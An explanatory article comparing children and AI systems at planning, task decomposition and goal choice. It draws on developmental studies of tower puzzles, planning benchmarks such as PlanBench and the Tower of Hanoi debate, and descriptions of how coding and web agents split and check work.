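# How AI systems compare with children at setting goals, breaking down tasks and planning

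## What is being compared, and who says children are ahead?

Throughout childhood, people learn to decide what to do, split a job into steps and carry out those steps. Developmental psychologists measure how these abilities grow, usually with small tasks suited to a given age. Computer scientists have tried to build the same abilities into machines since the 1950s, and the comparison with children is just as old. In the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing suggested that a programmer might do better to simulate a child's mind than an adult's.

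By late 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) could prove mathematical theorems that had defeated specialists, but some well-known researchers still held that any child can do things that no AI system can. Yann LeCun and Alison Gopnik have argued this most persistently, though their similar-sounding claims differ in substance. LeCun is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Gopnik is a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how children learn.

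LeCun makes the comparison with housework. In slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) wrote that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, and that no robot could do it. LeCun (2026) went further in *World Models*, a talk at the Swiss university ETH Zürich, asking how a ten-year-old can do most of what people want from a domestic robot without any training for it. "The first time you ask them, they can do it," he said. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reported that he repeated the point in Seoul on 12 October and compared the chores with the theorems and professional exams that AI now handles.

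Roboticists call this contrast Moravec's paradox: what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. LeCun explains it by saying that language models, the technology behind chatbots, cannot reliably predict what an action will do in the physical world. In a July speech in Paris, reported by Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he argued that these models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. Dina also reports that LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion to build the alternative he recommends, so he has a commercial stake in this explanation.

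Gopnik's version is about knowledge. Her July 2026 essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) explains the limits of current AI through three stories, one about a golem, one about soup made from a stone and one about a digital child. She has told the first two before. The golem is a clay creature of legend that comes to life and, in many versions, escapes control. In a talk that the John Templeton Foundation reported, Gopnik said that people now tell this story about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work), and that it does not describe current systems. In the stone soup folk tale, travellers promise soup from a stone and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. Her essay *Stone Soup AI*, from which the programmer Willison (2025) posted an extract, groups language models with print, libraries and Wikipedia as "cultural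 technologies", which people use to get at what others have already found out.

Children, on this view, find things out instead. In her column for the Association for Psychological Science, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence* (2022), Gopnik described a four-year-old who noticed the clock on Berkeley's bell tower and, after a few minutes' thought, decided that the builders had put it there so that children couldn't reach it and break it. GPT-3, then a leading language model, replied that the clock was there to tell the time. Gopnik credited children with two techniques that the models lacked. Children build abstract theories of how objects, living things and other people work, which let them go beyond what they have seen, and they explore, acting on the world to learn from the result. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the anecdote is evidence only about 2022, but the argument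 behind it is still current. A 2023 paper by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, made it more cautiously, saying that machines "may need more than large-scale language and image data" to innovate as a small child does.

LeCun sometimes comes close to this position. On the same day in Seoul, he said that current AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026). That is a large exception, since he concedes that in two demanding fields AI does more than replay knowledge.

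Gopnik's classification also calls the whole comparison into question. She wrote in 2022 that asking whether GPT-3 is intelligent is like asking whether a university's library is. If so, it makes little sense to rank a language model against a child. Her analogy seems to fit a model that answers one question and stops, but it less obviously fits a system that works for hours, detects failures and tries other approaches.

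### Five abilities in one kitchen

A ten-year-old told to tidy the kitchen before guests come needs at least four abilities to do it well: planning, task decomposition, goal inference and physical action. Children use a fifth ability, choosing what to do, when nobody has asked them for anything. People who claim that children are ahead tend to treat all five as one ability.

*Planning* means choosing a sequence of actions before carrying it out, by predicting what each will do. Someone cleaning a kitchen, for example, has to unload the clean plates from the dishwasher before loading it, and should leave the floor until last because crumbs fall off the counter. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and a Google executive, gives a more formal account based on what LeCun calls a world model, an internal representation that takes the state of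 the world at time *t* and an imagined action, and predicts the state at time *t* + 1. Running a sequence of imagined actions through the model produces a predicted final state, which a cost function then scores. In the version LeCun gave in Zürich, the score is zero if the task is accomplished and positive if it is not, and further cost terms can penalise harm along the way, such as a broken glass. Planning then means searching for the sequence with the lowest total cost. LeCun argues that a pure language model does no such search, because it produces each piece of text with a fixed amount of computation and moves on to the next. He grants that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best do a primitive form of it.

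*Task decomposition* means splitting a goal into subgoals that can be done separately and then combined. A subgoal is an intermediate state worth reaching because it makes the final goal reachable. For a tidy kitchen, the subgoals include clear counters, clean dishes and an empty bin. The child also has to finish each part and make the parts fit together, because carrying a dripping rubbish bag across a freshly mopped floor completes one job and undoes another. A person can use decomposition or planning without the other, for example when following a checklist without predicting anything, or when looking ahead to solve a sliding-tile puzzle without dividing it into parts.

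For long tasks, though, each needs the other, as LeCun's own example shows. A professor in a New York office wants to be in Paris tomorrow. The professor can't plan the trip as a series of muscle movements ten milliseconds apart, because there are too many of them and some of the necessary information is missing, such as how long a taxi will take to appear. Instead, the professor plans two steps, getting to the airport and catching a plane, and then treats getting to the airport as a goal with its own steps, such as going out of the office door, taking the lift and reaching the street. The splitting ends at actions that need no thought, like standing up from a chair. LeCun calls this hierarchical planning and told his audience in Zürich that how to build it into machines is "completely open". He was addressing people who work on AI agents as well as roboticists, so evidence from software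 tasks is relevant too.

*Goal inference* means working out what counts as success when nobody has said. The parent did not define "tidy". Guests will see the room, so a pile of bills should go in a drawer, but the birthday cake on the counter should stay where it is. Alphabetising the spices would waste time. It is unclear whether a half-finished jigsaw on the table should be put away, so a sensible child might ask.

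*Choosing goals freely* is different again, because in the example so far the parent chose the goal. Left to choose, the child might draw, build a fort out of the chairs, or decide that the guests need hand-made place cards. Researchers call behaviour autotelic when the person or system chose the goal and could have chosen another. LeCun's remark that ten-year-olds may not want to do the chores is incidentally relevant, because a child who would rather do something else has a goal that nobody assigned.

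That leaves *physical action*: gripping a wet glass, scraping a pan, getting round the dog.

A machine that fails to tidy the kitchen on request might lack planning, decomposition, goal inference or physical action. A chatbot could write an excellent plan but have no way to carry it out physically, while a robot could load plates flawlessly in the one kitchen where it was rehearsed but fail to infer that the cake should stay out. The ten-year-old in LeCun's example uses all four abilities, although the goal inference goes unmentioned, so the example alone doesn't show which one the machine lacks. Gopnik's example of a four-year-old is closer to choosing goals freely, since nobody asked the boy to explain the clock.

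LeCun and Gopnik seem to differ on how much free choice they want machines to have. LeCun does make room for curiosity. He says an eight-month-old in a high chair throws toy after toy on the floor because the child is still unsure how objects fall, and that a machine able to estimate the reliability of its own predictions should likewise try the actions it is unsure about. But he expects people to keep deciding what AI systems work on, even when the systems are better than people at solving individual problems. "We will still be their boss," he told Manyika. A machine that never chose its own projects would therefore still fit LeCun's aims, although it would lack an ability that children have.

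### What stands on the AI side

A language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then train it further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that pass a computer's check, such as a program that runs correctly. By itself, the finished model only takes in text, and often images, and puts out text.

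To make a language model act, engineers surround it with software called a harness. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, which are functions it can call to search the web, run a program, send a message or move a robot's arm. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and prompts the model to continue. This cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit. The model and harness together are called an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. The distinction between a model and an agent matters for any comparison with children because a model can get much more done in a good harness than on its own.

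The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Everything the agent needs at a given moment has to fit inside it, including the instruction, the steps so far and their results. On a long job, this record can outgrow the window. Many harnesses therefore let the agent keep written memory, which consists of notes or files that it saves outside the window and reads back later. A child who writes "still need to do the bin" on the fridge door is doing much the same thing, but would probably remember some of the afternoon without the note.

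Developers define "agent" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, quotes two definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's emphasizes a model's control over its own process and tools. Both leave the choice of task to the user.

### What "independently" can mean

The word in OpenAI's definition covers at least four questions: who supplies the goal, who supplies the steps, who checks the work and who decides that it is finished. In the kitchen, these questions can have different answers, as follows.

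| Situation | Goal | Steps | Checks | Decision to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent calls out each job in turn | Parent | Parent | Parent | Parent |
| A parent leaves a written list | Parent | Parent | Child | Child, at the end of the list |
| A parent says one sentence and goes out | Parent | Child | Child | Child |
| The child hears that guests are coming and starts unasked | Child | Child | Child | Child |

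Someone who prompts a chatbot line by line is in the position of the first parent. An agent given a single instruction often doesn't quite fit the third row. In software work, for example, a person has frequently written automatic tests beforehand, and the agent can rerun them until its code passes. The agent chose its own steps but relied on checks supplied by a human. A claim that an agent finished a task "on its own" can be compared with what a child did only once all four columns are filled in.

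A published framework covers some of the same ground. Bent proposed in 2025 to treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree, and the survey by Lassiter and Bent sorts existing tests along its five dimensions:

- environmental interaction, the system's understanding of its surroundings and its effect on them;
- learning and adaptation, its ability to improve its performance and change its behaviour;
- autonomy, its capacity to operate without external guidance;
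- goal-directed behaviour, its ability to form, understand and achieve objectives;
- temporal coherence, its consistency over time across memory, context and intent.

This is a better guide than a yes-or-no definition, since a system can score high on one dimension and low on another. For a comparison with children, though, the fourth dimension is too broad. Forming an objective is free choice, understanding one is goal inference, and achieving one takes planning and decomposition. An agent that carries out other people's instructions very well but never starts a project of its own would get a middling score that hid both facts. The second dimension covers something the kitchen example leaves out. LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, so by his definition a robot that needed ten thousand practice runs to load a dishwasher would show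 little intelligence, however well it eventually did the job.

### Which child?

Children of different ages need different amounts of help to tidy the kitchen before guests come. A four-year-old may put spoons away if an adult hands them over and points to the drawer. Many seven-year-olds can clear a table when told to, but may stop there and leave the pans in the sink. The ten-year-old in LeCun's example does the whole job from one request. These are rough expectations from family life, and children of the same age vary, but they are enough to show that anyone claiming "AI is behind children" needs to specify an age.

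People who say children are ahead use children of different ages to make the case. In the Zürich talk alone, LeCun cited babies a few months old for intuitive physics, a four-year-old to estimate how much data a child takes in by eye, a ten-year-old for chores, and teenagers for learning to drive. Each age suits the point it illustrates, but a machine that is behind a teenager at driving isn't necessarily behind a four-year-old at any particular task.

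The two versions of the claim also depend on age in opposite ways. LeCun's case gets stronger as children grow up, to age ten and beyond, because older children are better at housework. Gopnik, in the Association for Psychological Science column, cited studies in which children explored more than adults did, which would make younger children harder for a machine to match.

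## How far ahead can children and AI systems plan?

Psychologists usually measure planning with puzzles rather than everyday tasks. A puzzle has fixed rules and a known shortest solution, so an experimenter can see where a plan went wrong. Computer scientists use puzzles for the same reason, and often the same ones, which makes planning the easiest of the five abilities to compare. The comparison is still rough, because children have mostly been given small versions with the pieces in view, while AI systems have been given large ones described in text.

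### Two tower puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

Suppose three discs start on peg A and have to end up on peg C. It helps to reason backwards from the large disc. It can't move until the other two are off it, and it can't go to C unless C is empty, so the small and medium discs must both be on B before it can move there. Getting them to B is a subgoal, and is itself a two-disc puzzle. Once the large disc is on C, moving the other two from B to C is a second two-disc puzzle.

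| Move | Disc | From | To | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | A | C | Frees the medium disc |
| 2 | Medium | A | B | Starts the stack on B |
| 3 | Small | C | B | Empties C |
| 4 | Large | A | C | Puts the large disc in its final place |
| 5 | Small | B | A | Frees the medium disc again |
| 6 | Medium | B | C | Puts the medium disc in its final place |
| 7 | Small | A | C | Completes the stack |

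Moves 3 and 5 look like mistakes. Move 1 puts the small disc on the destination peg, move 3 takes it off, and move 5 returns it to the peg where it started. A player who always chose the move that made the pegs look most like the finished stack would refuse both moves and get stuck.

The same reasoning gives the number of moves in the solution. To move *n* discs, the player moves *n* − 1 discs out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the *n* − 1 discs on top of it. This takes twice as many moves as *n* − 1 discs, plus one, or 2^*n* − 1 in total. Three discs take 7 moves, five take 31, eight take 255 and twenty take 1,048,575. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) sets out the three-disc puzzle for a language model in this nested form. An instruction to move three discs expands into a two-disc instruction, a single move and another two-disc instruction, and each prompt contains only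 the next instruction the model has to handle.

People can also solve the puzzle without thinking about subgoals. In the table, every odd-numbered move shifts the small disc, always in the same rotation (A to C to B to A), and every even-numbered move is the only legal one that leaves the small disc in place. This rule works for any number of discs, though the direction of rotation depends on whether that number is odd or even. Someone who knows the rule needs no foresight, so solving a big Tower of Hanoi is not in itself evidence of planning.

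The Tower of London, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice devised, is harder to reduce to a rule. It has three coloured balls and three pegs, which hold one, two and three balls. The player has to turn one arrangement into another in as few moves as possible. There are 36 arrangements, so researchers can choose problems that take the same number of moves but require different amounts of foresight. In some three-move problems, each ball can go straight to its final place. In others, the player has to put one ball in a temporary place so that another can move.

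### What children manage at each age

Unterrainer, Ruh and colleagues (2013) studied this contrast between direct and indirect problems in *Planning Steps Forward in Development*. They tested 45 children aged four and five on a touch screen, and again a year later. A solution counted only if it took the minimum three moves. The younger group, average age four years and four months, solved about 75% of the direct problems but fewer than half of those that required an intermediate move. By six, most children could solve both. Since the four-year-olds solved most three-move problems when every move was obvious, they evidently understood the rules and could keep track of three moves. They had trouble seeing that one move would block another.

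Girls made most of this progress between four and five, and boys a year later. That finding needs replication, because the younger group had only 12 girls and 10 boys, and the main analysis used two problems of each type per child.

A maze task shows a similar change at a similar age. *Movement Matters! Understanding the Developmental Trajectory of Embodied Planning* (Musculus, Ruggeri and Raab, 2021) reviews an experiment by Völter and Call in which children moved a reward through several levels of a maze. To choose well, a child had to check which passages on later levels were open. Four-year-olds considered only the next level, while five-year-olds planned two levels ahead.

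As children get older, they also do more of their planning before they start. Brancaccio, de Chiusole and colleagues (2025), in *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning*, gave a tablet version of the Tower of London to 1,053 people in Italy aged 4 to 57. The tablet logged every tap, so the researchers could separate thinking before the first move from thinking between moves. On five-move problems they solved correctly, children aged four to eight spent about 35% of their time thinking before the first move and 34% thinking between moves. For people aged 14 and over, the figures were 52% and 21%. The younger children did plan, but they often started moving and worked out the rest on the way.

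The order of the moves supported this reading. Brancaccio and colleagues compared two statistical models of how people solve the puzzle. In one, the chance of a correct move depends on whether the person could solve the whole problem from the start. In the other, it depends on whether the person can solve what remains from the current position. Only the second model fitted the four-to-eight-year-olds. Both fitted the older groups, but the first fitted better. For ages 9 to 13, this was true only after the researchers removed one child who failed easy problems but solved a seven-move one.

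Researchers disagree about when planning reaches an adult level, partly because they measure different things. In the studies that Brancaccio and colleagues review, time spent planning before the first move starts to grow at about eight and reaches adult levels at 14 or 15. Accuracy also matured at 14 in several studies, but in others it kept improving into early adulthood. Musculus and colleagues report that planning matures at 15 for puzzles but at about 10 for choosing a grip, such as picking up a bar with the thumb pointing awkwardly down so that the hand will be comfortable once the bar is in its slot. Planning time is also hard to interpret because a long pause could mean more planning or slower planning, and in some studies it fell during childhood. Still, the ten-year-old in LeCun's example will probably keep getting better at planning for several years.

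### From PlanBench to *The Illusion of Thinking*

In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues began developing PlanBench, a test of whether language models can plan. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, a toy world where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time. The rules are written in a formal language called PDDL, which specifies what must be true before each action and what changes after it, so a program can check every step of a plan. The Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

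Early language models did badly at planning. Their plans read well but broke the rules, and results got worse when researchers replaced meaningful names such as "stack" with arbitrary ones. Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on PlanBench, and his colleagues concluded that the models could help other software plan but couldn't reliably plan alone, because they had no internal world model. LeCun gives much the same explanation.

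Developers then introduced reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several of them on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and let the main models write up to 64,000 tokens. They accepted any legal sequence of moves that reached the goal, even a roundabout one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, was nearly perfect with five discs and began to fail at about eight. Other models' success rates also dropped to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size.

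As the puzzles approached the size where a model failed, the model wrote out less of its working, although it was allowed to write much more. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, models still began to fail at about the same size. This second finding suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a plan rather than finding one, although many readers took it as a devastating result for AI planning.

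Critics soon challenged the design. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that models had too little room to write out the longer solutions. At roughly ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token answer has room for about 12 discs, and models sometimes stopped early with a note that the answer was being kept short. He also objected that some items in a second puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three. The Apple team still scored these items as failures. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran few trials.

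In a correction to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a blog post about the dispute, Shin (2025) wrote that Lawsen's comment was satire rather than genuine research. Its claims can still be checked. Lawsen concedes in the comment that most models failed before nine discs, well short of the length limit, and suggests that they misjudged how much they could write.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the objections using Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position already reached. The model still had trouble at around eight discs, so the output limit can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse. They had trouble from four discs onwards and often moved discs back and forth without breaking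 a rule. The critics were right about River Crossing. When given only solvable puzzles, the model got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where there are few safe ways to cross.

That last comparison shows that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A short puzzle in which most steps lead to a dead end can be harder than a long one in which every step is obvious.

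### Why small errors ruin long plans

Long puzzles are also hard because a solver has to keep getting the easy steps right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and no error can be repaired, then the probability that all *s* steps succeed is *p*^*s*. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step puzzle about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

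| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.9999% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 35% |

In the 99% column, the chance of success falls from 73% with five discs to 8% with eight. On a graph, that would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning, even though the solver is just as accurate on each move. This may explain part of the Apple result. It can't explain all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves on a 12-disc puzzle but got past 100 moves with ten discs. A constant error rate wouldn't make mistakes come sooner on a bigger puzzle, and it doesn't explain why the models wrote less working either.

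A system that makes one error per million moves has only about a one in three chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs perfectly. For an even chance, its error rate would have to fall to roughly one in 1.5 million moves. Mistakes matter less in housework, since a child who puts a plate in the wrong cupboard can move it later.

### Twenty discs, one move at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got a small, cheap language model through all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, asks the model for one move at a time. Each request contains a general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to a new request with no memory of earlier ones. This avoids errors caused by the model having to work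 from a long record of its own output. The error rate per move stayed roughly the same however many discs the puzzle had.

Isolation alone isn't enough, because the best models still made too many errors for a million moves. MAKER therefore asks the same question repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its errors agree on a single wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

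*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If a model is right 99% of the time on each move and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the wrong answer has about a one in 970,000 chance of winning. The model would then solve the whole puzzle about 34% of the time. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that to about 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move.

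Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, which made about one error per thousand moves. With a lead of three, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. That lead requires at least three requests per move, or more than three million in all.

Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent. If a model makes the same mistake every time it is given a certain position, the mistake wins the vote. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that such errors often came with rambling or badly formatted answers, so MAKER discards answers that are misformatted or longer than 750 tokens. In an earlier check, 10,000 random positions were each run twice, and none produced an error both times. But one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

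The designers broke the task down for the model. They made each move a step, wrote the strategy into every request and built the software that counted votes and passed positions along. In the kitchen, this would be like a parent calling out each job in turn while several children vote on how to do it. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test execution separately from what they call insight, and that how to discover good decompositions automatically is still an open question.

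The model could probably do more than the experiment required. When the researchers left the strategy out, language models most often proposed the same one the researchers had used. In Lawsen's small test, the models themselves wrote programs that contained the full nested decomposition. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have recalled the solution from its training text. For problems without a textbook answer, Meyerson and colleagues tried a version of MAKER in which some agents propose ways to split a problem in two and others vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

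### Current models

PlanBench is now close to solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model, averaged 97% across four PlanBench problem sets, including two with disguised names. Results still vary between models. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than inside a system that turned each problem into PDDL and worked from that. With the system, it scored 100% on three of the sets and over 90% on the fourth.

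Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 international planning competition, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools and had to write out the whole plan, which a program then checked. The researchers gave the same problems to classical planners, programs that search systematically through possible sequences of actions, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

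| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps without anyone splitting up the problem for it. By comparison, the models the Apple team tested failed at a few hundred moves.

The column with random names tests whether a model relies on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when every name became a meaningless string. It sometimes recognised the underlying puzzle anyway, but its performance held up almost as well in the four domains it never identified. It also wrote more reasoning for the renamed problems, which is relevant to LeCun's argument that a language model uses a fixed amount of computation on each piece of text. This is true of each token, but a reasoning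 model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens before it answers.

The models still have weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while the best planner on those problems solved 34. It also fell behind on Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a warehouse. Any valid plan counted, however long. In Blocksworld, the model often took every stack apart and then built the target from scratch, which avoids having to work out how one move affects another but usually wastes moves.

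In the Google DeepMind study *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to collect particular blocks from many towers and stack them in a given order. When each tower held one wanted block, the model could treat the towers separately, and it found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 wanted blocks. Over the whole set, about 58% of its plans were valid and 21% were the shortest possible. When every tower held two wanted blocks, so that digging out one affected the other, the model solved as many problems as before, but only 10% in the fewest moves, and its valid plans were 25–35% longer than necessary. Four-year-olds have the same sort of difficulty with three balls when one move gets in the way of another, whereas the model has it with dozens of towers and usually still reaches the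 goal by a longer route.

Mazes remain difficult for AI systems, although progress has been quick. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested leading models on Maze-Hard, a set of difficult mazes. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved 13 of 50.

The best models, then, can produce far longer plans than children of any age. However, the evidence comes from a narrow type of problem. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) argues that PlanBench and its successors, including ACPBench-Hard with its 13 domains, share the same underlying notion of planning and differ mainly in how they present problems to a model. In all of these benchmarks, the rules are stated completely and every legal move works. In contrast, a player in an unfamiliar game isn't told all the rules, and a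 robot's actions can fail.

Planning also gets harder for models when they have to act as they go. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 tasks in two forms. In the first, the model wrote a complete plan. In the second, it worked as an agent, using tools to look at the current state or change it, and any action that broke the rules ended the attempt. The second form should never be harder, because an agent can fetch the task description, write a full plan and then follow it. Yet the best result on solvable tasks fell from 78% to 40%. This drop is more informative than the scores themselves, which are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026 because the models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and old.

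Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. On the solvable tasks, most agents that failed had tried an action that the current state didn't allow. They changed the state far more often than they checked it. The four-to-eight-year-olds who did the Tower of London task also worked out their moves as they went along, but they could always see the balls, whereas the agents had to make a tool call to look.

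## How does an AI system turn one instruction into finished work?

Most instructions people give to AI agents lack the complete rules and exact goal of a planning puzzle. Suppose a parent asks a coding agent to make a web page where families can sign up for shifts at the school fair. The agent has to work out what the page should do, build its parts, check them and join them together. It does this through the harness's usual cycle of tool requests and results.

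### From an instruction to a list of jobs

The harness first puts together the text that the model will work from: the parent's sentence, the developers' standing instructions, the list of tools and perhaps some files about the school's website. The model then has to fill in what the sentence leaves out, such as how many people each shift needs, whether they can cancel and who can see their phone numbers. It can search for an answer, perhaps in last year's sign-up sheet, ask the parent, or make an assumption. A wrong guess about the colour of a button is easy to fix, but one about cancellations may mean rebuilding half the page.

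The person has to supply any information the agent can't find, but often doesn't realise anything is missing. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure what an agent could do and what their role was. Some misjudged when they needed to take over. They also hesitated to give instructions, because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response.

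Next, the model writes a plan. The plan is ordinary text, so it has to stay in the context window or the agent's written notes to influence later steps. Some harnesses pause at this point so a person can approve the plan. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on that works this way for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When asked to modernise an old program, Claude maps how the program's parts depend on each other and turns its behaviour into testable rules. It writes new code only after the user has approved a plan.

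Splitting the plan into jobs also means working out which jobs have to wait for others. Suppose the sign-up page needs a database (20 minutes), a form that saves to the database (30 minutes), reminder emails that read from it (15 minutes) and a final check of everything (10 minutes). One agent would take 75 minutes. Two agents could build the form and the emails at the same time and finish in 60. A hundred agents would also take 60, because the database, the form and the final check have to be done in that order.

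An agent can hand a job to a sub-agent, which is another run of a model with its own context window. The harness starts the sub-agent, gives it the main agent's instructions and returns its report. This lets jobs run in parallel and keeps their details from filling the main agent's window. But the sub-agent has only the information it is given or can look up. If the main agent doesn't mention that phone numbers are private, the sub-agent may print them on the page.

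In some systems, people have already decided how to split the work. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes surveys of scientific literature. Its designers divided the top level of the task among four agents, which are the same for every survey. One runs 20 to 30 variations of a search, another groups the papers by topic, a third writes the survey and a fourth grades it. The user supplies only a topic, and the system produces a survey in 15–20 minutes.

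### Testing, joining and stopping

After each job, the agent should test the result. The model chooses or writes a test, the harness runs it, and the model uses the output to decide whether to move on. Tests that the model writes for its own work can repeat its mistakes. If it built the page on the false assumption that nobody may cancel a shift, its tests will probably be based on the same assumption, and the page will pass. A person can help by supplying tests or examples of correct behaviour.

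The workflow Turner describes has two other safeguards. It runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results, and it adds deliberate defects to the code to see whether the tests catch them. It then gives a verdict of "proven", "partly proven" or "not proven". If nothing ran, the verdict is "not proven".

A result can also force a change of plan. If the school's server turns out to block automatic emails, the model has to find another way to remind people, and any job that relied on the emails changes too. The person may have to decide whether a printed list would do instead.

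Joining the parts creates problems that tests of the individual parts can't catch. The database might store each shift as a number, while the email program needs a starting time. Both could pass their own tests and still fail together, so a person or program has to test the whole page, ideally by signing up as a parent would.

A simple harness stops the agent when the model judges the work complete. A stricter one can keep the model working until a set of tests passes. In either case, a person still decides whether to accept the work. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* recommends defining "the target, certificate, and promotion policy", which seems to mean what to build, what evidence will show that it works, and when it may replace the old version.

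### Plan first, or plan along the way?

An AI agent can write a whole plan at the start and follow it, or make a new plan after every action. A fixed plan helps the agent stay focused on the goal, but the plan may be based on a mistake about the website or files the agent is using. Replanning after every action can correct such mistakes, but the agent may also lose track of the goal or repeat itself.

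In 2023, Archiki Prasad and colleagues proposed a compromise called ADaPT ("as-needed decomposition and planning"). The system first tries to do the whole task at once. If that fails, it splits the task into parts and tries each one, further splitting any part that fails. Easy tasks therefore need no elaborate plan. However, the system must recognise failure, because it never splits a task that it wrongly counts as finished.

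*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of plans for agents that use websites. The researchers first had five models attempt each of 381 tasks five times without a planning step. The tasks came from WebArena, a benchmark that runs on sandboxed websites. The main experiment used the 158 "hard" tasks on which all 25 attempts failed.

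One model received the task and a screenshot and wrote a plan. Another model, or a second copy of the same one, then carried it out in at most 30 actions. The plan was a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (an informal version of a computer program) or a prose narrative. For comparison, a single agent wrote a new list of subgoals at every step. Each arrangement had five runs per task.

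The researchers split the usual success rate into two numbers. One is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in five runs. The other is how often it succeeded on those tasks. Multiplying them gives the overall success rate. These are the results when Gemini 2.5 Flash did both the planning and the acting, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Plan | Tasks solved at least once | Success on those tasks | Overall success |
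|---|---|---|---|
| New list at every step | 9.5% | 39% | 3.7% |
| Fixed list of subgoals | 5.7% | 53% | 3.0% |
| Fixed checklist | 7.6% | 58% | 4.4% |
| Fixed pseudocode | 8.2% | 43% | 3.5% |
| Fixed narrative | 7.6% | 73% | 5.5% |

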